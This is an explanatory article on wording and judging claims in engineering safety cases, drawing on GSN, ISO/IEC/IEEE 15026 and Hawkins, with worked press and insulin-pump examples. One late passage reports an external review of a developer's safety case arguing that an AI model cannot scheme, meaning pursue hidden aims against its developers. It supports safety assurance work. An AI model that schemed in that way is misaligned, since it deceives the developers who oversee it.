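# Claims in safety arguments: writing a claim that can be confirmed or refuted, and judging whether it is strong

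## What a claim is and what it does in a safety argument

In safety engineering, a claim is a statement about a system that is either true or false and that someone tries to support with reasons. "The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant" and "a cage surrounds the drive belts" are both claims. A safety argument connects claims so that narrow ones that people can check give grounds for believing a broad one, called the top-level claim. The argument, its evidence and its stated assumptions together make up a safety case. Engineers use the broader term "assurance case" when the property may be something other than safety, such as security or availability.

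Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. After these disasters, people looking for ways to prevent more recommended that someone should have to argue explicitly that such a system is safe. The practice has since spread to railways, cars, aviation, medical devices and defence.

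### The parts of a safety case

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains an example small enough to take in at once, a fictional automated press in a factory. (The SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a way of drawing arguments as diagrams, in which each claim is a "goal".) One branch of the argument, slightly reworded, runs like this:

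- Top-level claim: the press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant.
  - Sub-claim: the press has sufficient protection against its drive machinery trapping an operator's hands.
    - Sub-claim: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
      - Sub-claim: the design provides adequate protection features.
        - Evidence: an inspection report.
    - Sub-claim: the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage.

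The reasoning joins one level of the argument to the next. Here the author argues hazard by hazard. The other two hazards on the list are that the plunger could trap an operator's hands and that the drive machinery could trap an operator's upper body. A separate line of reasoning is based on compliance with work-equipment law and technical standards. Documents describing the press, its operation and the plant provide the context that fixes what the words refer to, so the claim doesn't cover the same model of press in a different factory.

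An assumption is something the author relies on without offering support. The working group gives the example that the hazard list includes every credible hazard. The press argument depends on this assumption, because reasoning over the identified hazards doesn't cover any that the list leaves out. The argument is also unfinished, because the sub-claim about tampering has no evidence yet. The inspection report supports only part of that branch, since a cage doesn't protect people if an operator can open it while the belts are running.

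The developer of a system usually writes its safety case. Hawkins would have the design engineers also write the claims about operation and leave the operators to deal with them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists the readers: firms that will integrate or operate the system, certification bodies, auditors and regulators who assess it, and members of the public it may affect. Their decisions include whether to put the system into service, change it, collect more evidence or retire it.

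According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary standard numbered 15026-1, the approval authority, which makes the final decision, is often the buyer in a two-party deal and may be a government body where regulation applies. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) gives guidance on how device manufacturers and healthcare providers can use assurance cases to pass information about risks to one another.

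Reviewers generally know the system less well than the author does. According to the working group's GSN standard, they often have to do "industrial archaeology", digging the argument out of a heap of reports before anyone can judge it. The wording of each claim therefore matters, because a regulator who reads it differently from its author may approve something that nobody argued for.

### Why a claim has to be a proposition

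A proposition is a statement that is true or false. An argument gives readers who accept its premises a reason to accept its conclusion, and readers can't accept or reject as true something that is neither true nor false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's rules for GSN therefore require each goal to be a single statement with a subject and a verb, such as "System X can tolerate single component failures". "Fault tolerance" on its own is not a proposition because it only names a topic.

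A requirement can differ from a claim only in its verb. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 treats a requirement as a statement that expresses a need, with its constraints and conditions. "The press shall halt when someone opens the cage" expresses a need, and a press that keeps running violates it without making it false. "The press halts when someone opens the cage" is a claim, and the same press makes it false. A series of "shall" sentences can therefore read like an argument while asserting nothing about the machine as built.

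Evidence is not itself a claim, so a reviewer has to guess which claim it supports unless the author writes that down. A fault tree, for example, is a diagram that traces how combinations of failures could cause a hazard. As a document it is neither true nor false. Its conclusions might support the claim that a hazardous failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, while its introduction might support the claim that the analysts followed a company standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 defines evidence as data that "validates" the claim, which implies that evidence always supports it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance refers instead to artefacts "offered in support". This wording is better because a test report can turn out to be irrelevant or to count against the claim.

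An assumption is a proposition that differs from a sub-claim only in that the author takes it for granted instead of arguing for it. "The system has no common-mode failures" (no single cause disables several components in the same way) is true or false either way. If it is false, the conclusion loses support, just as it would if a sub-claim were false.

Slogans are harder to exclude by grammar. "Safety comes first in everything we do" has a subject and a verb, but reviewers would disagree about what state of the machine would make it false. "System X is safe" has nearly the same problem. The GSN standard permits an author to leave "safe" undefined in the top-level claim, on the ground that the argument beneath it supplies the meaning. Hawkins defines the term in his example, where the top-level claim is that an insulin infusion pump "is adequately safe for routine use". Context entries identify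 the pump by its design document and define routine use by the user's guide. They define "adequately safe" as having every hazard reduced as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a legal and engineering test of whether further reduction is worth its cost.

Hawkins's practice is sounder. If the argument supplies the meaning of "safe", an author who covers three hazards has in effect defined safety as freedom from those three, so an injury from a fourth would not count against the claim.

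### How the main sources define a claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 defines a claim as a "true-false statement" that sets limits on the values of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about those values, for a period and under stated conditions. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a goal contains a claim, which is a proposition that serves as a premise or a conclusion in the argument. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the British firm Adelard's description of its own notation, defines a claim as a statement that the author asserts and that someone can assess as true or false. In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM), a common model for the elements of an assurance case, a claim records a proposition, which may be true or false but not both.

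All four treat a claim as something that can be true or false, but the ISO definition adds a good deal more. Adelard gives "Unit testing is complete" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified" as model claims. Neither includes a range of values, a duration or a degree of uncertainty. They could still pass under 15026-1, because its notes list those items as things that a claim "potentially" contains. An author can therefore use the list as questions to ask about a draft claim.

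OMG's SACM also lets an author label a claim as asserted, assumed, axiomatic, needing support or defeated. The label records the state of the work on the claim, which is separate from whether the claim is true. If a claim isn't labelled "assumed", readers may expect an argument for it, but the author hasn't declared it false. These labels are useful because a safety case is incomplete for much of its life. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls claims that still await evidence "aspirational" and warns against letting them become self-fulfilling prophecies, where the assurance work looks only for results that confirm them.

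Adelard's phrase "can be assessed" matters because a statement may be true or false without anyone being able to find out which. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. It is verifiable if people can in practice obtain evidence that would settle, to a stated confidence, whether it is true. The claim "Nobody will ever reach the drive belts of this press while they are moving" is falsifiable, because one person reaching them would refute it. But it isn't verifiable before the press goes into service, because no evidence available by then could settle what every future operator will do.

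### Valid, sound, deductive and inductive arguments

The guidance from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group explains the logical terms with a standard textbook example: all men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal. The argument is valid, which means that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is also sound, which means that it is valid and its premises are true. If Socrates is instead a cat, the second premise is false, so the argument is unsound, though still valid. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, as this one does, because cats are mortal too. In these terms, arguments are valid or invalid, and claims are true or false. Engineers often speak of a "valid claim", and the phrase also appears in the standards, but it blurs this distinction.

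In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, while in an inductive argument they make the conclusion probable. For example, an argument might conclude that the press is acceptably safe from the premises that it has sufficient protection against each of the three listed hazards. As it stands, this argument is inductive, because the premises could all be true and the conclusion false, for instance if the control panel can electrocute the operator and nobody put that on the list.

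An author can make the argument deductive by adding the premises that the list contains every credible hazard and that a press sufficiently protected against every credible hazard is acceptably safe. The argument is then valid, but the doubt about the inference becomes doubt about the first premise, which no inspection of the press can prove.

Hawkins describes most safety arguments as inductive, because the argument and evidence give a claim some level of probability but cannot prove it with certainty. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, the people who list hazards may overlook some, and the claim usually concerns future use. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), standard 15026-2, lists several sources of uncertainty: the inference from supporting claims to the claim above them, the scope and relevance of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence.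 For example, an accurate inspection report on last year's version of the press would not be relevant evidence for a claim about the current version.

The standards are in some tension here. Both 15026-1 and 15026-2 define an assurance case as an artefact that provides a "convincing and sound" argument, and both define soundness strictly, as valid inference from only true premises. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a document with one false premise was never an assurance case, however carefully it was written, and that nobody could be sure of having written one until every premise had proved true. The GSN standard similarly treats an arrow between goals as an assertion that the supporting claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above.

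Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, take the strict reading as an aim. They want "indefeasible confidence", roughly confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. Logical soundness is one of their four perspectives on that confidence, alongside probabilistic assessment, dialectical examination (testing the case by argument and counter-argument) and residual risks. Their need for the other three suggests that soundness is a good aim, because pushing an argument towards validity exposes hidden premises that a reviewer can then challenge, but that it cannot serve as an entry test, because the truth of those premises is still in dispute.

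For reasoning that falls short of proof, safety engineers borrowed a model from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set it out in the 1950s. The model has six elements, and the cage around the drive belts can illustrate all of them:

- Claim: the press has sufficient protection against its drive machinery trapping hands.
- Data: an inspector found the cage in place.
- Warrant, the reason that links data to claim: a fixed barrier keeps hands away from whatever it encloses.
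- Backing, the grounds for trusting the warrant: injury records from machines with such barriers.
- Qualifier, the strength of the conclusion: "very probably".
- Rebuttal, a circumstance in which the claim might fail: a fitter removes the cage with the power on.

A rebuttal would have no place in a Socrates-style argument, since a validly drawn conclusion must be true if its premises are. In the press argument, the rebuttal is why the author needed the extra sub-claim about tampering, which the inspection report does not support. Toulmin's ideas heavily influenced the early development of GSN, yet the core notation has no symbol for a rebuttal. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group did not add a way to draw challenges, which many engineers now call defeaters, until version 3 in 2021.

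### The scope of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2

An author who wants a recognised template can follow ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, which structures an assurance case as a record with three fields: the top-level claim with its supporting argument, the set of evidence items, and a report that introduces the case. Each evidence item must include its scope of applicability, its uncertainty (including the credibility of its source) and its assumptions. Every identifier must refer to something unambiguously defined, or be a declared parameter or a generally accepted term. These requirements make cases easier to compare.

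The same document states that it places no requirements on the quality of the contents. BSI's *Systems and software engineering*, the British listing of an earlier edition, has the same exclusion. A case can therefore conform and still rest on a trivial top-level claim, or on evidence too thin to support it. Although the definition of an assurance case demands a convincing and sound argument, 15026-2 leaves readers to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Conformity helps them find the claim and its support, but they must judge its strength themselves. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group likewise says that using GSN "does not establish the truth" of an argument.

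The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, lost over Afghanistan in 2006, had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, wrote that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". As Hawkins reports, he concluded that preparing it with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

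## Wording the claim so that it is true or false

### One statement in each goal

A claim in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The noun phrase names what the claim is about, and the verb phrase asserts something about it. In "the pump stops when its reservoir is empty", the noun phrase is "the pump" and the rest is the verb phrase. A reference to evidence is a noun phrase alone, such as "inspection report".

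Each goal should hold one claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says two signs that an author has put in more are a second verb phrase and several noun phrases before one verb. Its example of a double claim is "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults", which it would write as two goals. This example shows neither sign because the two types of fault come after the verb, so authors also have to check what follows the verb.

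A double claim is still true or false, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 allows the claim under assurance to be a conjunction of several claims. Splitting a double claim helps the reviewer, though. If a design copes with common-cause faults but not with common-mode faults, the claim that it copes with both is false, and a reviewer can't tell from the diagram which half is false or which half a test report supports.

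The claim should also state the objective, not a means to it. The working group calls this mistake "jumping ahead" and gives the example of the top-level claim "Interlocks fitted to machinery". (An interlock stops a machine when someone opens a guard.) An author who starts there never has to argue that interlocks are the right protection. The working group suggests "risk associated with hazard X has been reduced" instead. That states the objective, but a reduction of one per cent would make it true. An author needs more than grammar to specify how far the risk has to fall, for how long and in what circumstances.

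### The parts of a claim in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1

The notes to the definition of "claim" in 15026-1 give the fullest list of what a claim can specify. ISO/IEC/IEEE published the current second edition in December 2025 to replace the 2019 edition. The new edition moves the words "called the claim's property" from the definition to a note, but the definition is otherwise the same in substance. Both editions list the same seven parts.

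The entry's number changed from 3.1.4 to 3.1.10. This can confuse readers of 15026-2, which dates from 2022 and still refers to 3.1.4. In the 2025 edition, 3.1.4 is the entry for "assurance case report".

The seven parts are:

- **The property.** This is what the claim describes or measures. The 2025 vocabulary defines a property as an attribute, and an attribute as something that people or machines can distinguish by quantity or quality. A draft fails this test if two people with the same records could disagree about whether the pump has the property. "Robustness" fails until someone defines it.
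- **Limits on its value.** These may be a single value, several values, a range or a region in several dimensions. They don't have to be numbers. "A cage surrounds the drive belts" concerns a property with two possible values and permits one of them.
- **Limits on the uncertainty** that the value lies inside those limits.
- **Limits on the duration** for which the claim applies.
- **Uncertainty about the duration**, for example because nobody recorded the exact day on which a device entered service.
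- **Limits on the conditions** under which the claim applies.
- **Uncertainty about the conditions**, for example about how closely patients will follow instructions.

The standard names the uncertainties about duration and conditions but does not explain them, so the examples of them here reflect one of several possible readings.

Verb tense also affects the period a claim covers. The ISO/IEC/IEEE text of 2019 explains that a requirement may concern what a property was, is or will be, and that the future usually matters most and is the hardest to know. "The pump passed its dose test" describes one past event. "The pump delivers the dose that the patient sets" also covers future use, so a passed test is not enough to confirm it.

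### Four example claims from 15026-2

In 15026-2, ISO/IEC/IEEE gives four example claims and says which part each one illustrates. All four leave a good deal unstated.

| Example claim, slightly reworded | Part that it illustrates | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate of the memory board is less than 10⁻³ failures per year | Limit on the value | Version of the board, what counts as a failure, temperature and load, years covered, degree of uncertainty |
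| The authentication certificate is valid until 31 December 2020 | Limit on the duration | Start date, time zone, whether the issuer may revoke it earlier |
| The probability that a specific hazard occurs in a year is less than 10⁻³ | Uncertainty about the conditions | Which hazard, one unit or a whole fleet, amount of use in the year |
| Software tests cover 99% of the code, and the supplier reviews the correctness of the remaining 1% | Limit on the uncertainty that the value meets its limits | Kind of coverage, whether the tests passed, what the review found |

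In the memory board claim, "per year" is easy to mistake for a duration. It is only the unit of the rate. A board that seldom fails for five years and then wears out would satisfy the claim in its third year and violate it in its seventh, and the sentence doesn't tell a reader which years count. A single failure doesn't refute it either, since the rate belongs to many boards over time: among 10,000 boards, the limit corresponds to ten failures a year on average. (How many boards someone would have to run, and for how long, is a question about evidence.)

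The certificate claim gives a clear end date but has two possible meanings. It could mean that the certificate lists that day as its expiry date, or that other systems will accept the certificate until then. If the issuer revokes the certificate in June, the claim is still true in the first sense but false in the second.

The label on the hazard claim makes sense if the hazard is a circumstance that would undermine some other claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE notes that an author can state a claim in terms of the probability that an invalidating situation occurs. For example, "the pump delivers the dose that the patient sets" might hold only while the battery works, and the author could add that the battery fails with a yearly probability below 10⁻³. Without that other claim beside it, the hazard claim reads just like the memory board claim, as a property (a yearly probability) with a limit on its value.

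The code coverage claim is the weakest of the four. It contains two claims, so it would break the GSN rule. The first is about coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests ran, and a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. The second is that the supplier reviews the remaining code, which stays true even if the review finds ten errors. An author can limit uncertainty in words by describing what someone did about the untested code, as in this example, but a reader can't work out from the claim how likely the software is to be correct.

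### Rewriting "the infusion pump is safe"

For Hawkins's insulin pump, an author can start from the bare claim "the infusion pump is safe" and fill in all seven parts in five steps. The model name and all numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. **Subject and property.** "Model P insulin pumps running software 4.2 seldom cause serious harm to patients." A context entry defines serious harm as death, or an injury that needs hospital treatment, when a clinical panel traces it to the pump. The author can no longer answer a report of an overdose by explaining that "safe" meant electrically safe, or defend the claim with results from another model. But no particular rate of harm contradicts "seldom".

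2. **Limit on the value.** "Model P insulin pumps running software 4.2 cause fewer than one case of serious harm per 10,000 pump-years." A pump-year is one pump in use for one year. The claim now rules out every underlying rate at or above that limit. With 20,000 pumps in use, the limit corresponds to two cases a year on average. Three cases in one year could be bad luck, while twenty would be very hard to reconcile with the claim.

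3. **Conditions, and uncertainty about them.** The author adds "when adults use them at home and follow the user guide for at least 99% of operating hours". By itself, a condition makes a claim rule out less: harm to a child or to a hospital patient no longer counts against this one. The gain is that the author has fixed the boundary in advance and can't move it after an accident. The 1% allowance matters here. If the condition were simply that patients follow the guide, the author could dismiss almost any injury by finding a step that the patient had once skipped.

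4. **Duration, and uncertainty about it.** The author adds "in each of the first four years of service, counted to the nearest month". This rules out a pump whose seals wear, so that its rate of harm passes the limit in the fourth year while the four-year average stays below it. "To the nearest month" allows for clinics that record only the month in which a patient received the pump.

5. **Limit on the uncertainty.** The author adds "with a probability of at least 95%, given the evidence in the safety case". This rules out relying on a low estimate from a small trial. Suppose 100 patients use the pump for a year and none suffers serious harm. The estimated rate is zero, but a pump with ten times the permitted rate would pass the same trial about nine times in ten.

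The complete claim is: "When adults use model P insulin pumps running software 4.2 at home and follow the user guide for at least 99% of operating hours, the pumps cause fewer than one case of serious harm per 10,000 pump-years in each of their first four years of service, counted to the nearest month. Given the evidence in the safety case, the probability that this is true is at least 95%."

Up to the fourth step, the claim is about pumps, and its truth depends on how often they hurt people. The fifth step makes it also about the evidence. The claim could then be false even with the pumps well inside the limit, if nobody has collected enough data to justify 95%. Hawkins wants every claim in the main argument about risk to concern the system or its parts, and he puts the reasons for trusting that argument in separate "confidence arguments" linked to it. An author who follows him would stop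 at the fourth step and record the 95% in a confidence argument. This makes the claim easier to judge, because a reviewer who rejects it can say whether the problem is the pump or the evidence.

The complete claim is also far too long for a box in a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends short goals, with definitions in separate context entries. The goal could read "Model P pumps meet harm limit L in home use", with context entries for the model and software version, the limit and its period, and the meaning of home use. In GSN, a goal's context entries also apply to every goal beneath it, so the author writes them only once.

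Context should contain only what a reader needs to understand the claim. In the working group's example, an author attaches a fault tree as context to a claim about a failure rate. The fault tree is there to support the rate, so it is evidence, and a reviewer who mistakes it for a definition may never check it.

### Language errors and how to repair them

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes four errors that its members have seen in real arguments. The repairs below are illustrative.

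An "essay in the box" is a goal that summarizes the whole argument. An example is "The blockage alarm, which the supplier has tested and which complies with the alarm standard, detects blockages quickly, so patients receive their full dose." This goal contains four claims and an inference, and a reviewer who doubts the inference has no separate part of the diagram to object to. A better goal is "The pump sounds an alarm within 30 minutes of a complete blockage in its tube." The test report becomes evidence for this goal, and the claims about the standard and the patient's dose become separate goals. An arrow in the diagram replaces the word "so".

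A statement is ambiguous if it has two or more definite meanings. A single word can cause this. British readers of "A warning light shall flash momentarily" expect one short flash, while American readers may expect the light to flash very soon. The claim might be reworded as "The warning light flashes once, for between 0.5 and 1 second, when the reservoir runs empty."

Word order can also make a claim ambiguous. The working group counts at least five readings of "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe", because the subject could be, for example, the software's requirements, the system's requirements, or the work of developing them. The writer has to choose a reading and also decide what the requirements should achieve, because a list of requirements can't hurt anyone and so can't be "safe" in the ordinary sense. A repaired claim could be "The functional requirements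 for the pump's software include at least one requirement for each hazard in the hazard log."

Words like "only" and "also" make a claim ambiguous when they stand before the main verb. "The controller only stops the motor when the reservoir is empty" may mean that the controller does nothing else when the reservoir is empty, or that it stops the motor at no other time. "The controller stops the motor only when the reservoir is empty" has just the second meaning.

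A vague claim has no definite boundary between true and false. The working group lists fourteen words that need a definition in verifiable terms whenever they appear in a claim, among them "appropriate", "effective", "normal", "often" and "timely". "The alarm is effective in normal use" contains two of them. A verifiable version is "The alarm reaches at least 60 decibels at a distance of one metre while the pump is in its carrying case."

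The list should also include "adequate", "sufficient" and "acceptable", which are just as vague. The working group uses them in its own model claims, such as "Design of press provides adequate protection features". An author who checks a draft only against the fourteen words would miss the vague terms most common in safety arguments.

In its discussion of vagueness, the working group also warns against claims that are too strong or too weak. A claim that uses "all", "any" or "every" may go beyond the evidence, because one exception refutes it. "Some hazards have been identified" is nearly impossible to refute and doesn't help anyone decide whether to approve a system. A broad term can also change its meaning between a claim and the goals that support it. For example, "software" in the top-level claim may cover everything that runs on the pump, while the goals below discuss only the application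 software. Nothing then supports the claim about the operating system. Writing "application software" or "operating system" each time makes the gap visible.

An oversimplified claim is clear but goes beyond the facts. The working group's example is "all hazards have been mitigated", written by an author who knows only that the major ones have been. A repaired version is "Each hazard that the hazard log ranks as major has a safeguard that passed its acceptance test." This version is weaker, which is useful because it prompts a reviewer to ask what happened to the minor hazards. Repairing a vague claim usually makes it easier to refute, but repairing an oversimplified one can make it harder to refute, so the author should tell reviewers that the new claim is weaker.

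### Controlled vocabularies for claims

Some researchers have tried to prevent these errors by restricting the words and sentence patterns that authors may use. Attwood, Conmy and Kelly, in *The Use of Controlled Vocabularies and Structured Expressions in the Assurance of CPS*, observe that less than a tenth of the first GSN standard dealt with language. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) They worked within OPENCOSS, a European project on reusing safety evidence across railways, aviation and cars, where suppliers may use the same word in different senses.

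The method combines a dictionary with eight types of claim. The dictionary has an entry for every term used in a formal definition and lists the permitted relations between terms, such as "safety measure mitigates fault". The types include claims that an analysis is adequate, that a component's development process is acceptable and that a design copes with a fault. Each type can have a sentence template with gaps, which the writer fills with terms from the project's dictionary.

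Defining relations as well as words is the more valuable idea, as their example of reused software shows. Suppose a supplier has shown that "software module Y is developed to safety integrity level SIL 4" under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The supplier now wants to use the software in an aircraft and claim that "software component Y is developed to design assurance level DAL A" under the avionics standard DO-178B. Both levels grade how critical something is, but a SIL belongs to a safety function, such as stopping a motor, while a DAL belongs to a piece of software and depends on how people developed it. The first claim can therefore be true when the second is false. Readers would miss this difference if a glossary defined both terms as "criticality level".

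The templates work less well. Attwood and colleagues apply them to a fictitious anti-lock braking system. One resulting claim is that range detection adequately mitigates a calculation bug in the brake processor, and that this "partially addresses" the hazard of an uncontrolled skid. The dictionary supplies the terms for the bug, the safeguard and the hazard, so readers know which ones the author means. But the sentence makes two assertions, which breaks the GSN rule, and it's hard to say what would refute "partially addresses". "Adequately" doesn't come from the dictionary. Attwood and colleagues acknowledge that people have to add that judgement, and they leave the problem of handling it in a formal vocabulary to future work.

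The paper gives only this one worked example and doesn't measure whether reviewers misread fewer claims. It gives good reasons to keep a shared dictionary, especially when several companies contribute to one safety case, but no reason to trust a sentence just because it came from a template.

### Whether to define "safe" in the top-level claim

"Safe" is the word that a controlled vocabulary handles worst, and it appears at the top of most safety arguments. The GSN standard lets an author leave it undefined there, while Hawkins immediately ties it to ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

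One of the working group's reasons is that context exists to give author and reader a shared understanding, so terms they both already understand need no entry. That is a weak reason for leaving this word out, because people who agree on everything else about a pump may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Its other reason, that the argument below the claim supplies the meaning, is stronger. At the start of a project, people may not have agreed on the criteria. Writing "the press is acceptably safe" lets an author begin with the real objective instead of a measure that happens to be available. The press argument also has two lines of support, one through hazards and one through compliance with law and standards, and a hasty definition might cover only one.

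The drawback is that the claim becomes easier to meet whenever someone removes part of the argument. If an editor deletes the goal about trapped hands, the top-level claim covers less but its wording stays the same, so a regulator who compares this year's claim with last year's would see no change.

Hawkins's definition prevents this because it covers all hazards, including any that the argument omits. Under this definition, "adequately safe" means that every hazard is ALARP, so the author's next step is to argue the claim hazard by hazard.

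But the definition has problems. Hawkins's wording requires all hazards to be "shown to be reduced ALARP". Read literally, this means a pump with excellent safeguards isn't adequately safe until someone has documented them. Leaving out "shown to be" fixes this. The word "reasonably" in ALARP is a harder problem, because two competent assessors may disagree about whether a further safeguard is worth its cost. The answer can also change without any change to the pump, if a cheaper sensor comes on the market. And treating each hazard separately can miss trade-offs. A pump that cuts off insulin at the first sign of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) reduces the risk of that hazard but may increase the risk of hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar).

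A numerical limit on harm, like the one in the rewritten pump claim, doesn't replace ALARP. A pump could cause fewer than one serious injury per 10,000 pump-years and still fail the ALARP test because a cheap alarm would halve that rate. Another could pass because there is no practicable safeguard left to add, yet injure more people than patients or regulators would accept. Observing the pump also can't show that one in 10,000 is the right limit. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so choosing the limit is partly a judgement about values.

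The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance on assurance cases expects a case to communicate and justify the criteria for acceptable performance. An author who leaves "safe" undefined in the goal should therefore still state those criteria somewhere in the case. The top-level claim is the best place to refer to them: "Model P pumps meet acceptance criteria C in routine use." Document C would contain the limit on harm and the ALARP test, and name the people who agreed to them. In GSN, the author can record why these criteria are the right ones in a separate element called a justification. If the criteria turn out to be wrong, someone has to issue a new version of C, and reviewers can see that the claim has changed.

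## The properties that make a claim strong

A well-worded claim can still be weak. "Model P pumps are grey" is unambiguous and easy to check, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether patients may use them.

### A checklist and its sources

IEEE's *Adoption of ISO/IEC 15026-2:2011* (2011) reproduces the first edition of 15026-2, which came closest to an ISO list of what a claim needs. That edition made compulsory four of the seven parts that 15026-1 now lists only as possible: the property, the limits on its value, the limits on uncertainty and the limits on conditions. It also required a claim to identify any relevant consequences or risks and, if the claim covered only some versions, which ones. ISO/IEC/IEEE replaced this edition in 2022, so an author can now conform while leaving out conditions that used to be compulsory.

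The British Independent Safety Assessor (ISA) Working Group's *Assessment of Safety-Related Compliance Claims (SRCC)* (2014) has a table of properties for certificates and similar documents declaring that a product meets a standard. It lists the issuer's independence and competence, then completeness, verifiability, validity and relevance. "Valid" here means genuine, unaltered and current, and "verifiable" means that a reader can trace the evidence and the competence of the people behind it. These properties help someone decide whether to trust a certificate, but a genuine and current certificate may still contain a vague claim.

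Other documents each contribute one rule. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises military projects on wording and arranging claims. *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides on assurance cases, opposes arguments based on process. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that an AI system can't help people carry out cyberattacks.

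The checklist below combines several of these documents, none of which contains all of it. It isn't exhaustive and leaves out, for example, the 2011 rule that authors must justify their choice of top-level claim. "Requires" means the source states a binding rule for anyone who claims to conform to it, "recommends" means it gives advice, and "implies" means the property follows from a definition or a remark.

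| Property | Question to ask of the claim | Source | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single proposition | Could one half be true and the other false? | SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, GSN standard | Requires |
| Unambiguous | Would two reviewers agree on what it refers to? | ISO/IEC/IEEE, 15026-2 | Requires, for identifiers |
| Relevant to the system and property at issue | If it were true, would it help with the decision? | SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, assurance case guidance | Recommends |
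| Bounded in scope and conditions | Which versions, uses and surroundings does it cover? | IEEE, 2011 edition; UK Ministry of Defence | Required until 2022; the Ministry recommends |
| About the system rather than its paperwork | Could it stay true however badly the system behaved? | *5 Criteria for Credibility* | Recommends |
| At the right level of detail | If a reviewer rejected it, would anyone know what to fix? | *Safety case template for frontier AI* | Recommends |
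| Refutable | What observation would show it to be false? | ISO/IEC/IEEE, through the definition of a claim | Implies |
| Within reach of obtainable evidence | Who could collect the evidence, and by when? | UK Ministry of Defence | Implies |
| No wider than its support | Does the support cover every condition in the claim? | IEEE, 2011 edition; SCSC Assurance Case Working Group | Required until 2022; the working group recommends |

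Reviewers shouldn't combine the answers into a score. The ISA Working Group points out that numerical weights let a high mark in one area cancel a low mark in another. For example, an irrelevant claim could gain marks for being unambiguous, even though that doesn't make it more useful.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes faults of this kind in Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was unable to scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Outside reviewers found an incomplete top-level claim and inadequately defined terms, as well as gaps in the reasoning and the use of evidence. These faults meant that a reader couldn't yet tell exactly what the company was asserting, but they don't show that the model could scheme.

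### Content and support

People call a claim "strong" in two senses. It may have a lot of content, meaning it rules out a great deal, or a lot of support, meaning the evidence and reasoning justify believing it.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use "strong" to describe how much a claim asserts when they call "Deployed system does not pose any cyber-risk" a very strong claim. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, use it to describe support when they write that assuring the completeness of a set of assumptions takes "objective and strong knowledge".

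With the evidence fixed, more content usually means less support. Suppose engineers completely block the tube of a model P insulin pump 300 times at room temperature, and the alarm sounds within 30 minutes every time. An author could use this invented test to support any of three claims:

| Claim: within 30 minutes, the alarm sounds after ... | An alarm that would make the claim false | Chance that this alarm passes all 300 trials |
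|---|---|---|
| every blockage | misses one blockage in 10,000 | about 97% |
| at least 99% of complete blockages at room temperature | misses slightly more than 1% of them | about 5% |
| more than half of complete blockages at room temperature | misses half of them | practically zero |

(The percentages assume that the alarm is equally likely to miss each blockage, whatever happened in the other trials.)

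The claim about every blockage has the most content and the least support. The test could hardly distinguish a perfect alarm from one that misses one blockage in 10,000, and the engineers didn't try partial blockages or other temperatures. The claim about more than half of blockages has very strong support but is nearly useless, because an alarm that misses four blockages in ten would satisfy it. The 99% claim is much better than either because it rules out far more than the claim about more than half, and the same 300 trials still support it.

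This pattern follows from a rule of probability. If claim A entails claim B, then B is true whenever A is, so P(A | e) ≤ P(B | e) for any evidence e, where P(A | e) is the probability of A given e. An alarm that sounds after every blockage also sounds after at least 99% of complete blockages at room temperature, so the 99% claim is at least as probable as the claim about every blockage.

The rule doesn't apply when neither claim entails the other, so the trade-off usually holds, but not always. Suppose an author narrows "the alarm detects 99% of blockages in home use" to "the alarm detects 99% of blockages in homes above 3,000 metres". The new claim covers fewer homes, but the old one doesn't entail it, because the alarm could detect 99% of blockages overall and still do worse at altitude. If all the trials took place at sea level, they support the new claim less than the old one.

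Barrett and colleagues describe the same choice for an AI developer. The developer can claim that there is no cyber-risk and accept lower confidence in the argument, or claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below some limit and have higher confidence. They illustrate the difference between a claim and confidence in it with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not how sunny the day will be.

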